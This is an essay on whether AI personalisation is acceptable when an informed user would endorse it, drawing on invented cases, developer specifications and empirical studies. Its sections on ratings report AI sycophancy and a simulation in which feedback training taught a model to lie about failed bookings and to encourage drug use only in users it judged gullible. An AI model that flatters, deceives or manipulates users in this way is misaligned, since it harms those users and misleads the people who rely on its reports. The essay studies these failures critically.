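# Informed user endorsement as a test of acceptable AI personalisation

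## What is personalised AI behaviour, and what does the endorsement test ask?

Informed user endorsement is a proposed criterion for deciding when an AI assistant may adapt its behaviour to the person using it. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can answer the same question differently depending on stored facts or guesses about the user. Under the criterion, such an adaptation is acceptable if the user, fully informed about it, would endorse it. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Medicine has long used a similar idea, since a doctor treating an unconscious patient often has to act on what the patient would have wanted.

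Developers already have to take a position on personalisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI added a section on context, memory and personalisation to its Model Spec, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave.

Personalisation means that an AI system adapts its behaviour to information it holds or infers about an individual user. Making a model chattier for every user is not personalisation, and neither is following an instruction in the message the model is answering, such as a request for a pirate voice. The system is personalising if it remembers that request and uses the same voice to answer the user's question about tax a week later.

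Information about a user can affect a model's answers in several ways. The most visible is through settings the user chooses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT users can pick a base style and tone in the Personalization menu and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use.

Memory is stored facts or summaries from earlier conversations that the product later gives the model, usually as text alongside the new question. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which a user asks for a three-to-five-year marketing plan. The model should recall the names of the three restaurants in the user's group from earlier conversations instead of asking again which business the user means. ChatGPT creates most of its memories without being asked.

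An inference is a conclusion about the user that the user never stated. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* may describe a mild example. The journalist was chatting with ChatGPT about an animated series and had written nothing stronger than "God damn" when the model introduced the f-word itself. He guessed that it had picked up his informal tone, but said the swearing might be an unintended result of OpenAI making the model more conversational in general. He liked the change but doubted that everyone would.

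The remaining route is training on the user's data. A developer can use one person's conversations or ratings (immediate judgements such as a thumbs-up) to adjust a model's numerical weights or a small add-on set of weights. Companies more commonly pool data from many users. Pooled training changes the model's behaviour for everyone, so it counts as personalisation only if the resulting model treats individual users differently.

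These routes differ in how easy it is to find out what the system would have done without the information. If the information is in a setting or a memory, an engineer can delete the entry and run the same question again. Information inferred from the current conversation is harder to remove, because the clue is often part of the question. For example, there is no obvious way to take the fear out of a frightened message about a lump and keep the question the same. For a model trained on a person's data, the comparison requires a second model trained without that data.

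### Style, substance and four cases

Some adaptations change only the style of an answer, such as its length, tone, vocabulary or layout, and leave the reader with the same understanding of the facts and options. Others change the substance by giving different advice, shifting the emphasis or leaving something out.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision lets the model adapt its style to preferences it infers, but not slant what it reports on the same basis. According to Infobae, the company removed most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that style should adapt to each user's preferences as shown by their comments and context. It kept a firmer rule about objectivity. A user may explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

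The line between style and substance is not always clear. Shortening an answer changes its style, but it also changes its substance if it removes a warning about a drug interaction. A warm tone conveys no facts about a product, yet it can influence someone's decision to keep paying for it.

Four invented cases, chosen to fall on different sides of these distinctions, will serve as running examples.

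1. The short-answers case. A user tells the assistant that she prefers short answers, and it gives her short answers from then on.
2. The softened-risk case. A user asks about the complications of an operation he is due to have. The system infers from his messages that he is anxious and gives him a softened account, in which serious problems are "uncommon" and the figure that other users would see is missing.
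3. The political-lean case. A user asks how rent control affects housing supply. The system has inferred her politics from earlier conversations, and its answer dwells on the arguments that her side tends to favour.
4. The cancellation case. A user asks how to export his chats and where to find the billing page. The system predicts that he is about to cancel his subscription, and its replies become noticeably warmer.

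Hardly anyone would object to the short answers. The softened account and the political lean both change substance based on a guess, but for different reasons. The softened account plausibly spares a worried man some distress, while the political lean mainly makes an answer more agreeable. The warmer tone changes only style, so a rule that required approval only for changes of substance would allow it, even though this is the case in which the user has most reason to suspect that the adaptation serves someone else.

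### The test in symbols

Write *i* for the information that the system holds or infers about the user. Let b(i) be the system's behaviour with that information and b(0) its behaviour without it. D is the disclosure, meaning the description of the personalised behaviour that the user receives before judging it. The endorsement test is then:

> b(i) is acceptable if the user, given D, would endorse b(i) over b(0).

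In the softened-risk case, *i* is the inference that the user is anxious. The standard answer b(0) includes the complication rate, say 3 in 100. The personalised answer b(i) replaces the rate with the word "uncommon". From D, the user learns that the system took him to be anxious, left out the figure for this reason, and would have shown it to someone who sounded calmer. The personalised answer passes the test if, knowing all this, he would still prefer it.

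Informed endorsement is approval given with knowledge of what the system adapts, what information it uses, and the purpose and effects of the adaptation. A user who would be indifferent has not endorsed the adaptation, even if they wouldn't complain about it, so on a strict reading it fails the test. That seems too harsh for trivial cases, such as adapting to a preference for metric units. A sensible reading would probably count indifference as a pass when little is at stake.

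The comparison with b(0) causes more trouble. The unpersonalised answer is itself something a developer designed, and its quality affects the result. If a company's default answers were cold and evasive, almost any personalisation would beat them, including some that users would reject against a decent default. The test also compares only two options. The anxious patient might prefer the softened account to a blunt statistic and yet prefer to both a third answer, which gives him the figure in gentle words with some explanation of what it means. As stated, the test passes the softened account anyway. One repair is to take the adaptation apart and put each piece to the user separately, so that approval of the gentle tone does not carry the missing number along with it. (A demand that b(i) beat every answer the system could have given would go too far, since even the short answers would probably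 fail it.)

Even with b(0) fixed, the formula leaves four matters open, and most of the disagreement about the test concerns them.

One is what D contains. In the cancellation case, the user might respond differently to two true descriptions of the assistant. He might well approve if the company told him that it "adapts its tone to your situation", but he might not if the company told him that it grows warmer when it predicts he is about to stop paying.

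The test depends on whether informed users would endorse an adaptation, so it covers users whom nobody has asked, which for most adaptations means nearly all of them. A developer could estimate their answers by asking a sample of users and generalising, having a model predict each user's answer, or reasoning from what people in that position usually want. These methods can give different answers, and none of them produces an actual decision by the user concerned.

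The formula also doesn't specify which version of "the user" should judge. The patient might judge while he is frightened, a month after the operation, or in an imagined state where he is calm and knows every relevant fact. Idealisation is the set of changes that turn the actual user into the imagined one whose verdict counts. In the political-lean case, after a year of leaning answers, the user judging them may hold firmer views than she began with, partly because of those answers.

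Finally, the test can give endorsement more or less weight. The formula uses "if", so informed endorsement is enough to make an adaptation acceptable. A weaker version would treat endorsement as one piece of evidence among several. An "only if" version would forbid every adaptation that an informed user would reject, however much good it did. Some writers would exclude certain things from personalisation whatever the user thinks of them.

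### Endorsing a response and endorsing a policy

A user can judge a single answer or the rule that produced it. A policy is a rule P that takes any information *i* and request *q* and returns a behaviour P(i, q). The test's b(i) is one output of such a rule. Approving the rule does not commit a user to approving every output, and a user can approve each output as it comes without approving the rule.

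The October 2026 Model Spec contains an example of the gap. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should order it if the user says they want it despite the earlier rule, but check first if they don't mention the rule. Clubic reports a companion example in which the user wants cupcakes for their child's class. There the model should not ask, because buying for a class party is not an impulse.

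The user here endorsed a policy on a calm day but does not endorse applying it in the moment of craving. OpenAI lets the later instruction override the earlier one if it is explicit. thezvi accepts this as a valid option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least so that undoing the earlier rule takes considerable effort. The endorsement test cannot decide between these positions until someone specifies whether the user is endorsing the cake or the rule about cakes.

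In the cancellation case, the result probably depends on whether users are asked about the reply or the policy behind it. Most people shown a warm reply and a cooler one side by side will choose the warm one. They might object to what triggered the warmth, but the trigger is part of the policy and isn't visible in the reply. The political-lean case is similar, except that the pattern builds up over time. A user might accept each slightly slanted answer, yet be dismayed to learn that every answer about public policy she had received for a year leaned the same way.

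In the softened-risk case, judging the policy rather than the particular answer has a practical advantage. Asking the patient whether he endorses the answer means telling him that it left out a figure, which undoes much of the softening. Asking him in advance how he would like the assistant to handle frightening medical information avoids this. But he must then predict his own wishes, and people with no diagnosis may be poor judges of what they will want to know after one.

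Whether to judge the response or the policy depends on the objection. It is natural to judge the response when the objection is to an error or omission in one answer, but an objection to a trigger, a purpose or a pattern can be captured only by judging the policy.

### What developers have published

No major developer has adopted the test in the form given above, but several have published standards that resemble parts of it, often in passages about influence or reliance in general.

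*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, has the most explicit language of endorsement. Anthropic overhauled the document in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The company explains there that by helpfulness it means help that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". In Anthropic's view, whether it is fine for someone to depend on Claude depends largely on whether that person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Coding is the standard example, since a person who wants a working program may be content never to learn how to write one.

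That passage concerns reliance, but extending it to personalisation is reasonable because both involve an assistant giving people what they want now in a way that may harm what they care about later. People who rely on Claude for code can usually notice that they are doing so, and reflection on what they already know may be enough. But a user who receives a softened account of a risk does not know that another version existed. The endorsement test adds D because reflection will not help him until someone supplies the missing facts.

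Anthropic's guidance on manipulation comes closer to supplying one. It treats Claude's reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also covers influence of any kind, personalised or not. The check works well in the cancellation case, since "I became friendlier because you looked likely to leave" is an awkward thing to tell a customer. But Anthropic's check depends on whether the assistant is comfortable with disclosure, whereas the endorsement test depends on how the user reacts to it, so the two can give different results. An assistant might be entirely comfortable explaining that it omitted a statistic out of kindness, to a patient who would be furious to hear it.

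Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to their immediate interests. The user's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for a behaviour to meet this standard. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which limits how paternalistic Claude can be. These two commitments are in tension in the softened-risk case, and one way to satisfy both is to find that the patient would endorse the softening if properly informed.

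*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. This account, too, is about assistants in general, so applying it to personalised answers is an extension. By its definition, the assistant in the cancellation case is misaligned because its warmth serves the developer at the user's expense. The definition also covers a concern about the political-lean case that the endorsement test cannot. A fully informed user might be delighted with answers that flatter her politics, but the harm from millions of such answers would fall on other people.

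OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec is the only one of these texts with a section on the use of context and memory. In Clubic's rendering of one sentence from it, a user should never have to wonder whether an answer without personalisation would have been better. This is nearly the comparison between b(i) and b(0), but it concerns the quality of the answer, and OpenAI does not say there who judges that quality or with what information.

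The document's worked examples require more than that sentence does. In one that Infobae reports, a model helping someone compare job offers may draw on a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible in its answer and lets the user correct it.

Another of OpenAI's examples is nearly the same as the invented political-lean case. A user who said "I'm a committed Democrat" in an earlier conversation now asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. According to the text that thezvi quotes, a good answer gives both the supporters' and the critics' arguments, and an answer that silently adopts the Democratic critique is bad. The political-lean case is, if anything, worse than OpenAI's, because its user never stated her politics.

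A third example concerns the source of the information. The user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and the model can see an old order confirmation, sent by a different restaurant, that mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to add a note about it to the new order without asking. Adding the note without asking violates contextual integrity, the principle that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which the person shared it. The right course is to mention the allergy to the user and ask whether to include it. thezvi agrees with the point but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with a severe allergy would order it. The example still shows a difference between OpenAI's position and the endorsement test. Most allergic customers would surely endorse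 adding the note, so doing it without asking passes the test, but OpenAI still wants the model to ask first.

The reason appears in the Spec's discussion of human agency. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately", which are close to the conditions under which an idealised user would judge. The model can raise these considerations, for instance before the user sends an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is about requests and choices generally, so applying it to personalisation is again an extension. On that reading, the model can use predicted endorsement as a reason to ask the user something, but not as a substitute for the user's answer. This restriction cannot apply to every adaptation, or the assistant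 would be asking constantly, and according to thezvi's summary, OpenAI tells the model to work context in silently or naturally where it can.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) had already committed that personalisation in its own consumer products should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest tier of its rules. Guidelines are defaults, such as the one against swearing, that a user's history can override without an explicit request. thezvi reports that the 2026 revision left the list containing this commitment unchanged. According to OpenAI's release notes, the October 2025 version also introduced a rule, which no user can switch off, discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The rule covers reliance in general, but it would apply to personalised warmth that had this effect.

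The cancellation case falls under a separate promise. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Warmth triggered by a predicted cancellation would break that promise whether or not the user liked it. All of this describes intended behaviour, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

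## Why not rely on users' consent or ratings?

The endorsement test depends on what users would say under conditions that almost never hold. Two simpler standards for whether an adaptation is acceptable rely on what users have actually done. The first is that the user agreed to it, for instance by leaving memory switched on. The second is that users rate the resulting answers well. Developers already collect both kinds of evidence.

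### Agreeing to a feature

Consent works well in the short-answers case because the user knew what she was asking for and can see whether she gets it. It works less well when a user agrees to a feature and then receives some behaviour that the feature makes possible.

Someone who switches on memory agrees that the system may keep facts from her conversations and use them later, but neither she nor the developer knows at that point which facts it will keep, what it will infer from them or which answers will change as a result. Agreeing to memory doesn't mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. A tenant who willingly gives her landlord a key so that he can fix the boiler has not agreed to let him read her letters. Similarly, the user in the political-lean case may be glad that the assistant remembers her job and her children's names, but she has not thereby agreed to the slanted answer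 about rent control, even though the same setting allows both.

A single switch also bundles good adaptations with bad ones. Suppose memory changes forty answers in a month and the user, if she knew about all of them, would welcome thirty-eight and reject two. She would have good reason to leave memory on, because she would lose more than she gained by turning it off. Her choice shows that she prefers the whole bundle to no adaptation. But the endorsement test compares b(i) with b(0) for each adaptation, and her choice provides very little evidence about those individual comparisons.

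In the softened-risk and cancellation cases, the memory setting may not be involved, because the system can draw its inference from the current conversation. If these users consented to anything relevant, it was probably the terms of service.

A developer could ask for permission for each kind of adaptation, or even each time the system adapts. But the number of requests would grow quickly, and people tend to click through frequent requests. A good request would also have to explain what the system adapts, from what information and why, which more or less amounts to asking for informed endorsement in advance.

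### What a rating measures

Ratings avoid the bundling problem because each one concerns a particular answer or conversation. But a user who gives an answer a thumbs-up has usually seen b(i) and not b(0), doesn't know that the system adapted anything, and judges within seconds of reading. The anxious patient who reads that complications are "uncommon" may feel relieved and give the answer a thumbs-up. The developer can learn from this that the answer pleased him, but not whether he minds the missing figure, because the patient doesn't know that a figure is missing.

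Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how far people's immediate approval departs from their interests in the case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. They first tested 11 models, which on average affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which the community had decided against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

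They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned these people to a version of the model instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

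After the live chat, participants whose model had taken their side were 25% more convinced that they had been right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where conviction rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

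Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. They also trusted the model more, were more inclined to use it again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer with only the ratings would conclude that the sycophantic version was the better product.

However, the experiments compared the flattering model only with a disapproving one, not with a balanced one. (The researchers note that people often read neutral replies as approval.) Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of an unfair critic, particularly in the live chats, where the model criticised the participant whatever had happened. For the same reason, it is hard to say that participants who felt more justified after a live chat were mistaken. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because participants' judgments could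 be compared with a community verdict. The researchers also assigned the sycophancy at random, so their experiments show which kind of reply gets higher ratings, not how a system adapts to a particular person.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same study that participants in the live experiment gave their ratings and then learned whether their model had been set to agree or disagree with them. If the researchers had asked for a second rating afterwards, they would have come close to measuring informed endorsement. They plausibly suggest, but didn't test, that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

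One of the experiments with imagined disputes tested a much weaker disclosure, telling some participants that an AI had written the reply but not that the reply flattered them. These participants thought less of the reply than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

### Ratings in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems outside the laboratory. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users'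 elaborate theories that people were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some type.

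The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

In a cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. Typical comments were "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the rated sample, conversations in which users had actually taken actions or made judgements at odds with their values scored well below average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs scored above average. Most users who had acted on such beliefs continued to hold them.

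This is roughly what we would expect if ratings depend on what users have found out. People who saw a message backfire rated the conversation poorly, while people who never discovered that a belief was false rated theirs well. But the evidence for this is weak. It is partly circular, because the researchers often identified a distorted action by the user's expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. The researchers could also detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

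Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the high ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to his brother might understand what he is giving up and still prefer it. If most satisfied users are like him, ratings and informed endorsement would largely agree. Ratings can't show whether they are, because a thumbs-up from someone who knowingly defers looks the same as one from someone who has no idea what is happening.

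### Training on ratings

Ratings matter more when developers use them to train models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

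Users' approval also misled OpenAI before the launch. It had tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post about the episode, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and added that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default can't capture every preference.

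That observation supports personalisation, but a model that learns what each person likes from ratings may also learn which people are easy to please in harmful ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, some months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to give more of the kinds of answers that had received a thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle.

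The model soon learned to tell simulated users that a booking had worked when the booking tool had failed, which the users couldn't see. When users asked about politics, the model inferred their opinions from the question and learned to agree emphatically, however extreme the opinion. This second behaviour is a cruder version of the political-lean case.

The most important result for personalisation came from a setting that resembled therapy. Simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the researchers varied how many of them would reward the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% would do so, training on pooled feedback from all users taught the model to recognise them from hints in their background, for example that they were gullible or overdependent on their therapist. The model encouraged these users and gave everyone else sound advice.

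Average ratings would never reveal this kind of problem, since nearly everyone receives good advice and the few who receive bad advice are delighted with it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either. In the 2% condition, the model's scores were no different from before training. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of making a booking instead.

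Under the endorsement test, the susceptible users would have to learn that the model encouraged them because people like them reward encouragement, and that it advised other users to stop. Few of them seem likely to endorse that.

These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into them. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The GPT-4o update later suggested that real ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, though OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people.

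Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer and used to score answers in training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, had it write several replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This barely raised or lowered the share of disempowering answers. The result is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model offered little protection.

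### Hidden influence and publicity

In all of these examples, users approve of something without knowing what the system is doing to them. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a reason to think that this ignorance is a wrong in itself. It defines manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Persuasion appeals openly to your ability to decide, and coercion takes away your acceptable alternatives. Manipulation leaves the alternatives in place and steers your choice by secretly exploiting a weakness. A companion paper by the same authors, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argues that manipulation can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

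Susser and colleagues give the example of a leaked Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", which advertisers could exploit. Facebook replied that the report was misleading and that the tools were not for targeting advertisements. But Susser and colleagues point out that the company didn't deny that its insights could be used to influence vulnerable people. An AI assistant may be even better placed to do this, because people tell it their worries directly.

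The positive argument for the endorsement test is that, if hidden influence is the problem, a natural check is to imagine revealing it and ask whether the user would still accept it. In the cancellation case, the warmth works partly because the user takes it for ordinary friendliness. Once she knows that a prediction about her subscription triggered it, she will probably discount it, as she would a salesman's compliments, and resent the attempt to influence her.

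This argument has a gap, because an adaptation that the user would approve of if she knew about it is still hidden from her until someone tells her. The account of manipulation as hidden influence therefore seems to support actual disclosure more directly than it supports the endorsement test. But Susser and colleagues' definition requires subversion as well as concealment. If an assistant switches to metric units without the user noticing, few people would call that manipulation. The endorsement test helps to separate influences like this, which are merely unnoticed, from those that the user would resist if she noticed them.

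The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes open. A man whose mother sighs that she will be spending Christmas alone again may know exactly what she is doing and still give in. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. They choose a method because it works and are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the other person.

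Klenk's objection exposes a limit of the endorsement test. Suppose the company in the cancellation case announced its policy openly. Some users might read the announcement, not object, and still find it harder to leave an assistant that was so nice to them. A few might even endorse the warmth because they enjoyed it. The policy would then pass the test for those users, but the company would still be using friendliness to keep customers rather than to help them decide. On Klenk's view this would presumably still be manipulation. The test can catch open manipulation only if the disclosure states the purpose and the user objects to it.

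In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. As a safeguard, they put the burden on the person doing the influencing, using what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle. Under this principle, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Thaler and Sunstein think private companies should observe the same limit.

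A company can apply this principle by asking itself what it would be prepared to say in public, without having to predict what users think. The policy in the cancellation case fails because few companies would want to explain it to their customers, which is much the same reason it fails Anthropic's check on manipulation.

The softened-risk case is harder. It isn't clearly manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, since the softening is meant to spare the patient distress, not to steer him towards the system's own ends. A company could also publicly defend a policy of using gentler wording with people who seem frightened and giving them the figures if they ask. But a patient who knew the policy and read that complications were "uncommon" could infer that the system had classed him as frightened and withheld a number. Once the policy was public, the softening would work only for patients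 who hadn't heard of it or had forgotten it, and for those who were content not to ask.

Patients in that last group have something close to informed endorsement, but others would want the number. The publicity principle judges the policy once for everybody, whereas under the endorsement test the softened answer can be acceptable for one patient and unacceptable for another. Neither consent to a general setting nor a rating from a patient who doesn't know about the number can distinguish between these patients.

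### The case for consent and ratings

Defenders of consent and ratings make a good point that both are harder to invent than a hypothetical endorsement, because they record what users did. An auditor can check the log to see whether a user switched on memory, and can count thumbs-ups, but can't look up what she would have said after reading a disclosure she never saw. A company can conveniently claim, without asking its customers, that they would endorse an adaptation if they understood it, and it also gets to write the imaginary disclosure.

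A user's actual decision should also take priority over any prediction of what they would endorse. If a user switches memory off, the system should stop using it, even if the developer is confident that the user would endorse the results on reflection. Philosophers disagree about how much moral force there is in agreement that a person would have given but never did.

The GPT-4o episode also offers some support for ratings. OpenAI monitored early use of the update, including user feedback, and concluded within two days that something was wrong. The company also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which seems right, since people generally know when an answer annoys them. A thumbs-up is less reliable evidence that nothing did, because satisfied users may not know what they are missing.

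A company can influence even genuine consent and ratings by choosing the default setting, the wording beside the switch and when to ask for feedback. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the thumbs-ups were genuine, but the model got them by telling some users what they wanted to hear and lying to others about their bookings. Checking that each rating was genuine would not have revealed this.

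The endorsement test should therefore not replace consent and ratings. Consent should still decide whether a system may keep information about someone, and negative ratings help reveal problems. But the defenders are right that a company shouldn't be able to justify an adaptation just by asserting that informed users would endorse it. In the cancellation case, where the company profits from the warmth, it should provide answers from actual customers who knew what had triggered the warmth.

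## What would a user have to be told in order to judge?

Customers can give useful answers about the warmth only if someone has properly described the policy to them. In the endorsement test, D stands for that description. "The assistant uses your information to give you more helpful answers" might pass as a description of all four running examples, but nobody could tell the short answers from the softened risk by reading it.

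To compare b(i) with b(0), a user needs to know what information the system used and whether she stated it or the system inferred it. She needs to know how the answer differs from the one she would otherwise have received, whose purpose the difference serves, and how it is likely to affect her over time. She also needs to know what alternatives she could have.

### A disclosure for the softened-risk case

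The patient in the softened-risk case might receive the following notice, which is as fictional as the case itself.

> You asked about the complications of your operation. Because you asked in three messages today whether people die during it, the system inferred that you are anxious. You did not say so, and the inference may be wrong. Without it, the answer would have told you that about 3 in 100 patients have a serious complication. Instead, it called serious complications "uncommon". The aim was to spare you distress. People who receive gentler answers also use the assistant more, which benefits the company. The gentler answer may help you sleep before the operation, but it may also leave you less prepared to discuss the risks with your surgeon. We do not know which is more likely. You can have the figure on its own, the figure with an explanation of what it means, or no figures unless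 you ask.

Any of these sentences could change his verdict. He may not mind the system inferring his mood from this morning's questions, but he might mind a great deal if it had used a conversation last spring about his panic attacks.

If he had written "I'm terrified, please go easy on me", he would have come close to asking for the softer answer. He learns from the notice that the system guessed. Perhaps he asked about deaths because he was updating his will, in which case the softer answer didn't help him and left out a figure he wanted.

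How the change is described probably matters most. "We adjusted the tone of this answer" would be true, but he would probably approve of it without learning that a number had been left out. If he is told only that a figure was left out, he has to decide whether he wants to know it without knowing what it is, and he may imagine a risk far worse than 3 in 100. If he is told the figure, he can judge whether the omission mattered, but he can no longer choose not to know. Including the figure seems better for judging an answer he has already received, since he can't compare two answers if he has seen only one.

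A company would most like to delete the sentence about its own benefit. Without that sentence, the softening looks like simple kindness, and the patient has less reason to wonder whether the company would have kept the policy if gentler answers had driven people away. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) gives some idea of how people react to a commercial purpose. The researchers built a chatbot that inferred users' age range, gender, occupation and interests from the conversation and included advertisements in its answers. When asked about the benefits and drawbacks of such advertising, 26 participants mentioned manipulation.

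Effects over time are the hardest part to describe accurately. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. The researchers randomly gave them a model with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile drawn from a questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days passed, but this happened just as much without personalisation. A notice warning that "personalisation may make you feel closer to the assistant" would therefore be misleading, because in this study the increase in closeness came from using an assistant at all.

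Personalisation seemed to have one effect that users would struggle to notice. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster with the model that remembered earlier conversations, but participants' own ratings of how much they had shared showed no such difference. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so a fair notice could say only that memory "may" lead people to share more. The study also covered only five days of relationship advice, so we can infer little from it about how a year of softened medical answers would affect users.

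The notice ends with the alternatives because the patient may prefer a third answer, the figure with an explanation, to the two the test compares.

### What users know now

Users currently receive almost nothing like this notice. The nearest thing is probably ChatGPT's list of saved memories, which users can read and edit. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories. These came from 65 of the 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European data protection law and donated it to the researchers.

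The researchers searched the messages that preceded each entry for words such as "remember" and "store". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%, which means that ChatGPT created about 96% of the entries without a detected request. (A keyword search will miss some requests in other words, so the true share may be a little lower.)

About 52% of the entries contained what the researchers call psychological information. One entry recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". But the category is broad, and most of these entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. The researchers sorted the entries with GPT-4o, whose labels matched their own on 93% of the judgements in a sample they checked by hand.

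Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's documentation says the model is trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as restating or summarising something the user had said, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", the model saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably right but isn't what he said.

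These figures come from a small group of volunteers, mostly in the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations. The researchers also warn that OpenAI may change how memory works, so the percentages describe only the version they studied. A more lasting limitation is that a list of memories covers only the first thing a user needs to know. If the anxious patient opened his list and read "User is worried about surgery", he still wouldn't know that his answer was missing a number.

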